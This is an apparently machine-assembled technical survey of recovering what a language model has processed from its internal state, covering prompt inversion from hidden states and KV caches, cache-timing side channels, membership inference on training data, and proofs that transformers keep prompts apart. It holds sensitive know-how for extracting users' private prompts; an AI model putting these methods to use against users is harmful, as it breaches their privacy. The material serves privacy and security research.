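# Reconstructing what an AI system has seen from its current internal state

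## What can be reconstructed, and from which internal states

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. As it runs, it computes large arrays of numbers that depend on the text, using its weights, which are numbers fixed by training that stay the same for every input. The arrays and the weights together make up the model's internal state. Reconstruction means working backwards from such a state to what went into it. Inferring the past from the present is generally called retrodiction, and recovering an input from the state or output it produced is called inversion.

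A model contains traces of the text it is currently processing, such as a user's question to a chatbot, and of its training data, the documents that shaped its weights, perhaps a year earlier. These traces are in different parts of the model's internal state, so what an investigator can recover depends heavily on which parts they can access.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A typical one is Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. It has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*). Suppose the prompt is "The patient takes warfarin" (warfarin is a drug against blood clots) and the model's tokeniser cuts it into five tokens: *The*, *patient*, *takes*, *war* and *farin*. The model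 replaces each token with its own row of 4,096 numbers from a fixed table. Anyone with the table can look up which token a row belongs to, so the rows don't yet hide the prompt.

The five rows then pass through the 32 layers in turn. Each layer takes in one list of 4,096 numbers per token and puts out another, and that list is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Part of every layer is an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, set out the arithmetic. The layer multiplies the list xᵢ for token i by three weight matrices, which gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. (Models like Llama also rotate the query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position.) It then compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to and including i:

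aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ/√d), for t from 1 to i

Here d is the length of a key. The layer sums the values vⱼ, weighted by aᵢⱼ, and the result feeds into the token's next hidden state. Because the sum stops at i, the hidden state of *takes* depends only on "The patient takes". This lets an investigator recover a prompt one token at a time, starting from the left.

Processing the five tokens produces 5 × 32 = 160 hidden states, or about 655,000 numbers. The model also stores the keys and values of every token at every layer in a KV cache, because the next token's query uses them and recomputing them at each step would be slow. It computes the probability of each vocabulary token coming next from the last-token state, which is the hidden state of *farin* at the top layer. The weights do not change.

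Hidden states normally disappear once the computation has moved on, but the cache is designed to persist and grows with each token. Luo and colleagues point out that services usually encrypt the connection to the user but almost always process, move and store the cache unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow the model too much. The cache may therefore be easier for an outsider to obtain than the hidden states.

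### Models that keep a recurrent state

Other models do without a growing cache. They keep a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that they update at each token. *Mambalaya* (2026), a paper on running the recurrent model Mamba faster, contrasts the KV cache, an "uncompressed record of every token", with Mamba's state, a "compressed summary". (A recurrent model also computes a hidden state for each token at each layer as it runs. The difference is in what it keeps afterwards.)

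Several recent models combine the two designs. Qwen3.5-4B has 8 attention layers and 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's recurrent state takes up 50.25 MiB regardless of prompt length, while its attention layers add 32 KiB of cache per token. A five-token prompt leaves 160 KiB of cache, and a 100,000-token prompt leaves about 3 GiB. The cache and the recurrent state are the same size at roughly 1,600 tokens.

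Each recurrent layer holds several matrices S and updates each of them by the rule

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, scales down everything already in the matrix. The rest of the formula looks up the value stored under the key kₜ and moves it towards the new value vₜ, with βₜ controlling how far. A token therefore partly overwrites what an earlier token stored if their keys are similar. This is why the Qwen Team (2026) keeps one full-attention layer in every four. They write in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* that no fixed-size memory exactly reproduces direct retrieval of single tokens.

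Chen and colleagues give an example in which two prompts share their first 350 tokens and then differ. After processing the first prompt, a server can delete every cache entry after the 350th, leaving exactly what the shared part produced. A recurrent state has already absorbed the later tokens, so a server using one needs a copy it saved at token 350 or earlier. An investigator faces the same difference, because a cache keeps a separate entry for each token while a recurrent state combines them all.

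A hybrid such as Qwen3.5-4B still has a per-token record in its eight attention layers, so someone who obtains its complete state also obtains that record. Each recurrent layer also stores a short window of recent input features in their original order, as *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes, so the last few tokens probably leave a more direct trace than the rest.

### Two targets and four grades of success

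The prompt about warfarin changed the hidden states and the cache and left the weights alone, so the weights by themselves hold nothing about it. With training data it is the other way round. Each document nudged the weights during training, and it affects the hidden states of a later prompt only through them. (Gradients, the update signals that participants in shared training exchange, are a case in between. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, list several methods that recover training text from those.)

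Reconstruction can succeed at different levels, and it is easy to mistake one level for another. The strictest is recovering the exact text, with every token in the right order. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) reports this level of success with GPT-2 Small, recovering 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the hidden states at a single layer. The paper also proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different states.

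A looser standard for reconstruction is recovering the text's meaning. Dong and colleagues reconstructed a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The result scored 86.88 out of 100 for matching tokens and 95.19 for similarity of meaning. A reader could learn almost everything about what the consultation covered, but couldn't be sure that the drug's name or the dose was correct.

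Sometimes the goal is only to learn whether a system has seen a particular text, and this can be done without access to its internal state. *CachePrune* (2026) describes attacks on services whose users share a KV cache. The attacker sends a request containing some text and times the reply, and a quick reply suggests that another user's prompt had already put that text in the cache. Luo and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because common systems store the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. An attacker must therefore guess 16 tokens at once, and a vocabulary of about 100,000 gives some 10⁸⁰ combinations. This is a good objection to reading unknown prompts, but a much weaker one when the attacker only wants to confirm a text they already have in mind.

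The last grade concerns the order or source of training data, such as whether a model was trained on a certain collection of books, or on one set of documents before another. An answer at this grade need not include any of the data itself.

### Who holds what

Attackers and auditors can have the same access to a model's internals. In split inference, a user's device runs the first layers of a model and a remote server runs the rest, so the server receives hidden states for every token and may well have the weights too. A cloud company that hosts a model can hold the weights and the cache. A safety auditor may receive hidden states to look for signs of factual errors or of attempts to get round the model's rules. Dong and colleagues treat such an auditor as a possible attacker who follows the agreed procedure but secretly stores the states and later inverts them to recover users' prompts.

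Rights holders, such as a novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books, usually have only the model's outputs, unless the company has published the weights. They want to know whether their work was in the training data. A patient may want to know the same about their medical record, because its presence in the training data of a model for some disease could by itself reveal the diagnosis. Researchers who run an open model themselves have full access to it, and mostly want to learn what its internal states represent.

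The usual terms for access are used inconsistently, so it is safer to check exactly what the investigator has. *White-box* commonly means that the investigator has the weights, but the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) adds the full training set to the definition, then notes that nobody with the training set would need to infer membership. *Black-box* commonly means that the investigator can only send queries and read answers, but Dong and colleagues use it for someone who sees every hidden state and lacks only the weights.

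Reconstructing the current input becomes much harder with each loss of access. With the weights and a state for every token, an investigator can check any guess by running it through the model and comparing states. When the weights are unavailable, Dong and colleagues first look for a public model from which the target was derived. If there is none, they train an inversion model on the attacker's own examples to turn states into text. This model scored 81.6 for matching tokens on inputs of about 1,000 tokens. Exact recovery from the last-token state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. A single vector may still be enough for a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a state. Where only next-token probabilities are available, trained inversion models can recover the text approximately.

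Testing whether an item was in the training data depends much less on access to the model's internals. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) reports that tests using only outputs do nearly as well as tests using the weights. The best strategy depends mainly on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the item. Anyone can compute the loss from the model's output probabilities, unless the service returns only text.

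| Target | In hand | What to do | Best result to expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current input | Weights, and the hidden states or KV cache for every token | Run candidate tokens through the model from left to right and keep the one whose state matches | Exact text |
| Current input | Hidden states for every token, no weights | Find a public model the target derives from, or train an inversion model | Most of the wording |
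| Current input | One vector or a recurrent state | Train an inversion model, or a probe for one property | Meaning, or that property |
| Current input | Next-token probabilities | Train an inversion model | Approximate text |
| Current input | Response times of a service with a shared cache | Send a candidate text and time the reply | Yes or no about that text |
| Training data | Probabilities, with or without weights | Compare the loss on the item with the loss on similar items from outside the training data | Yes or no about that item |
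| Training data | Weights and hidden states | Train probes on models with a known training history | Source or order |

### Where the methods came from

The methods in the table are older than today's language models. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, worked with networks that classify photographs, and they cite still earlier attempts at inverting neural networks. Given the code Φ₀ that a network had computed from a photo, they began with random noise and adjusted an image x step by step to minimise

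‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how far the code of the guess is from the target code. R penalises images that look unnatural, and λ weights this penalty. Several layers kept photographically accurate information. But the method produced five different images from the same 1,000 numbers near the network's output, all practically equivalent to the network. The starting noise and R determined the details that the code did not specify. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn codes back into images, and recovered colours and rough outlines even from the predicted class probabilities. Dong and colleagues' attacks on language models still use these two approaches, optimisation against the model and a trained inverter.

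The term "model inversion" comes from medicine. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a formula that predicts a patient's warfarin dose from age, height, genes and other facts. An attacker who knows the patient's actual dose and some background can use the formula to infer a gene variant. The attacker tries each variant and picks the most likely one, based on how well the predicted dose fits the real one and how common the variant is. This beat guessing from the base rates by up to 22 percentage points. A year later, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed faces from a face-recognition system, using a person's name and the system's confidence scores. They adjusted an image until the score for that name was high. For one of the three systems they attacked,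 skilled human judges could use the resulting image to pick the person out of a line-up close to 95% of the time.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, objected that results of this kind need not reveal anything about the training data. If gene variants and warfarin doses are correlated in the whole population, a good model lets anyone infer the genes of people who were never in the data. Fredrikson and colleagues had found their attack about 4% more accurate for patients in the training set, so some but not most of the leak was specific to those patients. To isolate that part, Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow" models to imitate the target, on data they had chosen themselves, and recorded how the shadow models' outputs differed between items inside and outside the training set. They then trained a classifier on those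 differences and used it to infer whether an item had been in the target's training set. On models trained by Google's and Amazon's services on 10,000 shopping records, its median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Probing dates from 2016, when Adi, Kermany and colleagues, in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to predict a sentence's length, its words and the order of two given words from a single vector representing the sentence. The classifiers got the order right in up to 91% of cases with vectors from a recurrent network, and in 70% with plain averages of word vectors, even though an average does not depend on word order. Adi and colleagues attribute the second result to the tendency of some words to come before others in ordinary language, which a classifier can learn.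 The 20 points above the 50% expected by chance therefore came from regularities of English, and a reconstruction from any state can gain accuracy in the same way.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a probe on each layer's activations without changing the network. Each probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the layer's activation and W and b are learned. Probes on deeper layers did better, even though a later layer can't hold more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. The information becomes easier for a simple classifier to extract with depth, so a probe can fail on a layer that still contains the information.

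In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) used probes to read information from Mamba's recurrent state. They named a person, gave the model a long list of people and their professions, and tested whether a probe could read the named person's profession from the state after the model had processed that entry. When they put a marker word before the right entry, the probe did better and succeeded at earlier layers. On a similar task with phone numbers, the same marker more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists. The marker didn't change the state's size, so size can't fully explain what a recurrent memory fails to hold.

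## How much of the past an internal state can hold

### Inferring a past from a present

Working out a prompt from a hidden state is one case of a problem that physicists also meet, for instance when they ask where a drifting particle started. Rupprecht and Vural (2018), in *Limits on Inferring the Past*, set it up with Bayes' theorem. If a system is now in state w, the probability that it started in state a is

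R(a | w) = T(w | a) · P₀(a) / Σ T(w | a′) · P₀(a′), summed over every possible start a′

T(w | a) is the probability that a system starting in state a ends up in state w. P₀(a) is the prior probability of a, before anyone observes w. In a language model, apart from rounding effects, T is always 1 or 0, because a given prompt either produces w or does not. Given w, the prompts that produce it have probabilities proportional to their priors, and all others have probability zero.

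A one-bit memory shows how a past can become unrecoverable. The memory starts at 0, reads one bit at a time, switches to 1 when it reads a 1, and then stays there. After three bits, a memory of 0 means the input was 000, but a memory of 1 could have come from any of the other seven inputs, and no method can tell which from the memory alone. The past is lost even though the rule is deterministic, because the rule sends different inputs to the same state.

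The prior can still rank the seven candidates. If only one bit in a hundred is a 1, then it is 99% certain that the three bits contained exactly one 1, though each of the three positions is equally likely. Rupprecht and Vural measure what remains unknown by the retrodiction entropy, which is on average

H(past) − I(past; present)

H is the uncertainty about the past, in bits, before looking at the state. The mutual information, I, is the number of bits by which looking at the state reduces that uncertainty, so H − I bits remain. If all eight pasts of the one-bit memory are equally likely, H is 3 bits, I is about 0.54 bits, and about 2.46 bits remain. If H is small to begin with, a reconstruction can be accurate even when the state carries little information about the past.

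When different states can lead to the same next state, the number of possible pasts can grow with each step back. *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems* (Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues, 2025) studies rules such as f(x) = 4x(1 − x), which sends both 0.35 and 0.65 to 0.91. Each step back typically doubles the number of candidates, so n steps leave 2ⁿ of them. For example, three steps from 0.35 lead to 0.88111296, which has eight possible starting values. The paper ranks candidates by simplicity, which favors 0.35 and 0.65 because they are short decimals, while the other six, such as 0.7312…, have decimals that never end. The ranking helps only for some rules and starting values, and it assumes that the true start was simple, which is again a prior.

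Whether a state loses information about its past also depends on whether the dynamics pull different starting states together or push them apart. Rupprecht and Vural calculate this effect for particles jostled by heat. Particles in a valley settle towards the bottom, and eventually their positions hold no information about where they began. But particles rolling off a hilltop spread out, and some information about their starting points always remains in their positions.

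### What a perfect predictor could discard

Language models learn to predict, which raises the question of how much information about the past prediction requires. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2009) answers this for stationary processes, random sequences whose statistics are the same at every point in time. It first proves that prediction and retrodiction are equally effective, meaning that seeing everything before a symbol leaves the same uncertainty about it as seeing everything after it. The two uncertainties are equal because each is the entropy of a long block of L symbols minus the entropy of a block of L − 1, and in a stationary process a block's entropy depends only on its length.

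However, the two tasks can require different amounts of memory. Two pasts that lead to the same forecast are interchangeable for prediction, so an optimal predictor only needs to store which group of such pasts the actual one belongs to. Grouping futures by what they imply about the past gives the corresponding minimum for retrodiction. Ellison and colleagues give the example of a process that repeatedly writes a random bit, followed by another 1 if the bit is 1, or by a second random bit and then a 1 if it is 0. If the random bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, prediction needs three groups and an average of 1.52 bits of memory, while retrodiction needs four groups and 1.85 bits.

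Either figure is tiny compared with the sequence itself. The process produces 0.6 bits of new information per symbol, so 1,000 symbols carry about 600 bits, and a perfect predictor can discard all but one or two of them. Language demands more. Ellison and colleagues cite work in which the information shared between a text's past and future grows with the square root of its length, so a text four times as long has about twice as much worth keeping. That is still far less than the whole text. (The result also assumes stationarity, which a prompt that switches from English to computer code hardly satisfies.)

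Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, carry retrodiction over to simulated environments in which developers test AI agents before release. Suppose that a simulated warehouse robot ends up blocking a fire exit, and the tester wants to know which starting conditions make this likely. She can compute a retrodictive belief,

rₜ(s₀) = Pr(S₀ = s₀ | all actions and outcomes up to time t)

which gives the probability of each starting condition in light of everything that followed. Running the simulation itself backwards is a stronger demand. Rosas and colleagues prove that it works only if the next state and the current action together contain everything that the agent's actions reveal about the current state. A simulation without actions always meets this condition. So does one where the next state and the action fix the previous state exactly. Retrodictive beliefs do not need the condition,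 but they do need the simulator's transition probabilities. The tester has these because she built the simulator. Nobody has them for the real world.

### Why transformers keep different prompts apart

A transformer could, then, predict well while merging a great many prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that in exact arithmetic it almost surely merges none, even in the last-token state alone. Their proof does not fix the weights and compare prompts. They fix two different prompts, s and s′, and ask which weights θ would make them collide. With r(s; θ) for the last-token state, they define

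h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

which is zero exactly when the two prompts share a state.

The first step is to show that h is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. The parts of a transformer all have this property: matrix products, the exponentials in attention, normalisation with a small constant that prevents division by zero, and smooth activation functions such as GELU. Combining real-analytic functions gives another one, so h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area.

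To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one choice of weights θ with h(θ) ≠ 0. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token, they switch off the rest of the network, so that the last state is just that token's embedding (its row in the model's input table) plus a code for its position, and they give the two tokens different embeddings. If the last tokens match, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copy what is there. The set of weights that make s and s′ collide therefore has zero volume. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has finitely many pairs of prompts, and the union of finitely many sets of zero volume also has zero volume. Initial weights drawn at random from, say, a Gaussian distribution fall in this union with probability zero.

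Training then moves the weights, and might conceivably move them into that set. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with

φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss and η the step size. This map is real-analytic as well, and so is the determinant of its matrix of derivatives, which measures how much the step stretches or shrinks small volumes. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the determinant is not zero everywhere, so by the same rigidity it is zero only on a set without volume. Elsewhere a step can stretch or bend a region but cannot flatten it. It follows that the weights from which a step would lead into a collision have no volume themselves, and the random start had probability zero of landing on them. The same argument covers any finite number of steps and any choice of training batches. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches a small change to the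 proof that extends the result from hidden states to the probabilities of the next token.

 That paper (2026) also notes that real weights and activations are floating-point values of finite precision, not the real numbers of the proof.

The theorem also assumes a decoder-only transformer, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, with smooth activation functions and step sizes between 0 and 1. Słowikowski and Majewski point out that the proof does not cover models whose tokens attend in both directions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the training argument to other smooth optimisers such as Adam, but omits clipped gradients and low-precision updates, both common in practice. One can also easily build a model that deliberately violates the theorem by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, so that replacing one with the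 other changes nothing downstream.

### Searching for collisions

A proof that two states differ gives no idea of how far apart they are, so Nikolaou and colleagues also measured the distances. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion or so pairs. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

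| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances between states grow with depth, but so do the lengths of the state vectors. Von Strauss found that the distances, divided by the average vector length at each layer, stay roughly constant through the network.

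In a second search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states lay closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. Again they found no collision in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens yields some 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts. But GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, which would give roughly 13 billion pairs across all ten prompts.

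Neither search focuses on the pairs of prompts whose internal states are most likely to be hard to tell apart. Two random web pages differ almost everywhere, and when two prompts differ only in their last token, that token's embedding feeds directly into the last-token state. A harder test would use long prompts that differ in a single token somewhere in the middle, or in how often something is repeated.

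Nikolaou and colleagues also tested quantised models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory. They again found no collisions, and they write that quantisation more than doubles the smallest distance. Their own numbers support this for 8-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, the distance rose from 1.274 to 2.281 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.136 to 1.748 for Mistral, which is less than double. (The full-precision values differ from those in the table above, so the two comparisons evidently used different set-ups.)

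### Margins and rounding

Von Strauss measures the separation within a set of prompts by its margin m, the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts. If every error is smaller than m/2, each disturbed state is still closest to the state of its own prompt. This is no longer guaranteed at m/2, because errors of that size can move the two closest states to the same point halfway between them. SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering prompts, tolerates noise up to the same kind of limit.

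Rounding is one source of error. Rounding each of a state's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ moves each number by at most δ/2 and the whole state by at most √d · δ/2. No two prompts can collide, then, if

δ < m/√d

For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096 and √d is 64, so a rounding step smaller than 1/64 of the margin won't cause collisions. Larger steps might.

To test when rounding gives different prompts the same internal state, von Strauss drew prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts and rounded the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to evenly spaced levels. Rounding to 8 bits, or 256 levels, produced no collisions. Rounding to 4 bits, or 16 levels, produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The levels had to span the largest value in a layer, so a few extreme values made the steps coarse for all the others. Using a separate scale for each coordinate would probably merge fewer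 prompts.

This result is consistent with those on quantised models because the two experiments rounded different things. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights, and the model then computed states that could still take finely spaced values. Von Strauss rounded the states themselves, so that experiment is the better guide to what an investigator loses when a system compresses the states it stores.

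Some prompts produce nearly identical states even without extra rounding. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that, if the influence of position fades with distance, adding another copy of a sequence's last token changes the last-token state by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows. This happens because attention takes weighted averages, and one more copy of a token hardly changes an average over many. In Gemma 7B, at a length of about 50, the states for two strings of repeated ones were nearly as close as the machine's precision allows. Varying the digits delayed the convergence, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

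A toy calculation shows how this fits with the theorem. Suppose a model stored only the average of its input. For 300 ones and a zero the average is 0.99668, and for 301 ones and a zero it is 0.99669. The averages differ, as the theorem requires, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, stores both as 0.99609 because it has no values between 0.99609 and 1.

Behaviour suffers as well. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, a Google model, for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero, and at about 300 digits it began to answer "one". It did better when the zero came first. They attribute this to information from an early token having many routes to the last state, through the tokens in between, while the last token has only one. This part of their analysis assumes, among other simplifications, that the attention weights do not depend on the input. *Continuity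 and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the proof of collapse covers only the special case of a repeated last token, and studies more generally how little a small change of input can matter in decoder-only transformers.

### Counting bits

Finite precision limits how much a hidden state can hold, even if the states are perfectly spaced. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so specifying one token takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits, and 65,536 bits can specify about 3,860 tokens. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, so some of those prompts must share a state. The model accepts prompts of around 128,000 tokens, so on real hardware its last-token state cannot be injective over all the prompts it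 accepts.

The limit of 3,860 tokens applies to arbitrary strings, most of which are gibberish. Real text is more predictable, so more of it can fit. If a good language model needed an average of 3 bits to specify each token of some kind of document, 65,536 bits would be enough for nearly 22,000 tokens of it. Both figures assume that the state uses every bit to tell prompts apart, which nothing in training pushes a model to do, so an investigator may be able to extract much less from one vector.

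A KV cache has no fixed capacity because it grows with the prompt. Qwen3.5-4B's cache uses 32 KiB per token, roughly 15,000 times the space needed to specify the token. The cache would run out of room for a long prompt only if the machine ran out of memory.

A recurrent state has a fixed size, so a long enough prompt will always exceed its capacity. Qwen3.5-4B's recurrent state is 50.25 MiB, or about 420 million bits. Even at 20 bits per token, that is enough in principle to distinguish arbitrary prompts of 21 million tokens. If this state loses track of a 10,000-token prompt, the cause is something other than a shortage of bits.

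Each update overwrites part of the state matrix. If the key kₜ has length 1 and the update strength βₜ equals 1, looking up that key afterwards returns exactly the new value vₜ, whatever the matrix held there before. Earlier states that differed only in the value under that key therefore become identical. If βₜ is below 1, the old value survives in part, but the factor αₜ keeps shrinking it. At α = 0.99, a contribution shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size after 1,000 tokens, and a 16-bit format would round it away next to newer contributions of ordinary size. Keys also interfere with each other. If they have 128 entries, at most 128 of them can be mutually perpendicular, and beyond that number a simple lookup returns a mixture of values.

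In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained transformers and recurrent models, including Mamba, to repeat a string they had just read. The transformers learned the task from far fewer examples and were better at copying strings longer than those in training. The paper also proves with a counting argument that a model with a fixed-size state must fail on most random strings once the strings contain more bits than the state can hold. Among models trained on ordinary text, transformers were also much better at copying passages and looking up numbers in a phone book given in the prompt.

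Copying is only an indirect test of what a state contains. A model that fails to repeat a string may still hold information about it that its output layers do not use. The state's contents also depend on the prompt. In Yarden and colleagues' experiments, the marker word helped by changing what the model stored in the state. An investigator who does not control the prompt has to work with whatever the model happened to store.

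### Running a computation backwards

In principle, one can design a computation that never merges different states, an idea that comes from the physics of computing. Rolf Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) that erasing a bit unavoidably releases heat. A device that resets a bit to 0, whatever it was before, must release at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far less than present chips use per operation. The information about the old bit passes into the random motion of the surroundings, where nobody can practically retrieve it.

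Charles Bennett showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) that no computation has to erase information in this way. A machine can record whatever each step would otherwise discard, copy out the answer at the end, and then run all the steps in reverse, which clears the record and restores the input. The one-bit memory becomes reversible if it saves every bit it reads, but it then needs enough storage to hold its entire past input.

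Some neural networks avoid most of that price through their structure. Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, split each layer's input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and compute

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂) and y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

Each layer of a reversible network takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂) and y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁). The inputs can be recovered by computing x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂). This recovery is exact up to rounding error for any functions F and G, including ones that map different inputs to the same output. Training normally requires the activations of every layer, and a reversible network can recompute them from the last layer instead of storing them.

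No general formula recovers an ordinary transformer layer's input from its output. The layer's normalisation step gives nearly the same result for a vector and its double. The injectivity theorem does not provide a formula, because it covers only the finite set of states that actual prompts produce, not every vector a layer could receive. Investigators therefore normally reconstruct a prompt by running candidate prompts through the model and comparing the resulting states with the observed one.

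Training is a computation too, and Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, ran it backwards. They wanted to know how settings such as the learning rate affected the final result, and for this they needed the weights at every step, which would have taken far too much memory to store. They used gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a running velocity v alongside the weights w:

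vₜ₊₁ = γvₜ − (1 − γ)∇L(wₜ) and wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + αvₜ₊₁

Here α is the learning rate and γ, a number below 1, sets how much velocity carries over. Subtracting αvₜ₊₁ from the current weights gives the old weights, and recomputing the gradient there makes it possible to solve for the old velocity. This would be enough in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, multiplying by γ pushes digits off the end of each number, and the reversed run soon drifts away from the original. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore stored the lost digits. At γ = 0.9, these amount to log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits per weight per step, about 200 times less than storing every 32-bit weight at each step.

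Developers do not normally keep these bits, and without them an ordinary training run cannot be reversed. Keeping them would take a lot of storage. At 0.15 bits per weight per step, a model with 8 billion weights trained for a million steps would need about 150 terabytes.

A step of gradient descent without momentum can also merge different weights, even in exact arithmetic. For a single weight θ with loss θ⁴/4 and a step size of 0.1, the update θ − 0.1θ³ sends 0, √10 and −√10 all to 0. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, which only requires that a step not flatten whole regions. Near a minimum of the loss, training tends to draw different starting weights together until rounding makes them identical.

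Even a perfect record of the lost digits would not reveal the training data. Each backward step recomputes a gradient, which requires the same batch of documents used in the forward step. Maclaurin and colleagues had the data and recovered the earlier weights. Someone with only a model's final weights has neither the data nor the earlier weights. The final weights do store some information about the documents, but that person has to infer it statistically.

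## Recovering the exact prompt from hidden states or a KV cache

An investigator who has a model's weights and its state for every token of a prompt can usually recover the prompt word for word, working from left to right. A token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so once she knows the earlier tokens, the only unknown that affects the next state is the next token. She runs the known tokens through the model followed by each candidate for the next one, keeps the candidate whose computed state matches the observed state, and repeats the process for the following token.

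GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, which is too many to search. Finding the tokens one at a time makes the search manageable, because it takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million.

### A worked example

Take a toy model with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The state of each token is its own embedding plus half the state of the token before it. The prompt *c a b* then produces the states

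(1, 1), (1.5, 0.5), (0.75, 1.25)

The investigator sees these three pairs of numbers and knows the rule. Nothing comes before the first token, so its state is simply its embedding, and only *c* gives (1, 1). For the second token she runs each candidate after *c*:

| Candidate | State of its second token | Distance from the observed (1.5, 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *c a* | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| *c b* | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.41 |
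| *c c* | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 |

The second token is *a*. After *c a*, the three candidates give (1.75, 0.25), (0.75, 1.25) and (1.75, 1.25), so the third token is *b*. (In this toy she could also subtract half the previous state and read off the embedding. A transformer offers no such shortcut, but she can always run it forwards.)

Suppose noise changes the second state to (1.7, 0.8). This is 0.36 from the state for *a*, 0.73 from the one for *c* and 1.39 from the one for *b*, so she still picks *a*. If the noise had instead produced (1.5, 1.1), an error of 0.6, the state for *c* would be closer than the state for *a*, and she would pick the wrong token.

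The margin here is 1, the smallest distance between any two of the three candidate states. As with whole prompts, recovery is certain to be correct if the error is less than half the margin. The observed state is then less than 0.5 from the true candidate's state. Every other candidate's state is at least 1 from the true one, so it is more than 0.5 from the observed state. A larger error can cause a wrong choice only if it points towards another candidate.

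This margin compares only prompts that are identical up to their last token. It is at least as large as the margin over all possible prompts, which is the relevant margin when an investigator has only the last-token state. Having a state for every position therefore helps with noise as well as with the size of the search.

### Choosing which tokens to try first

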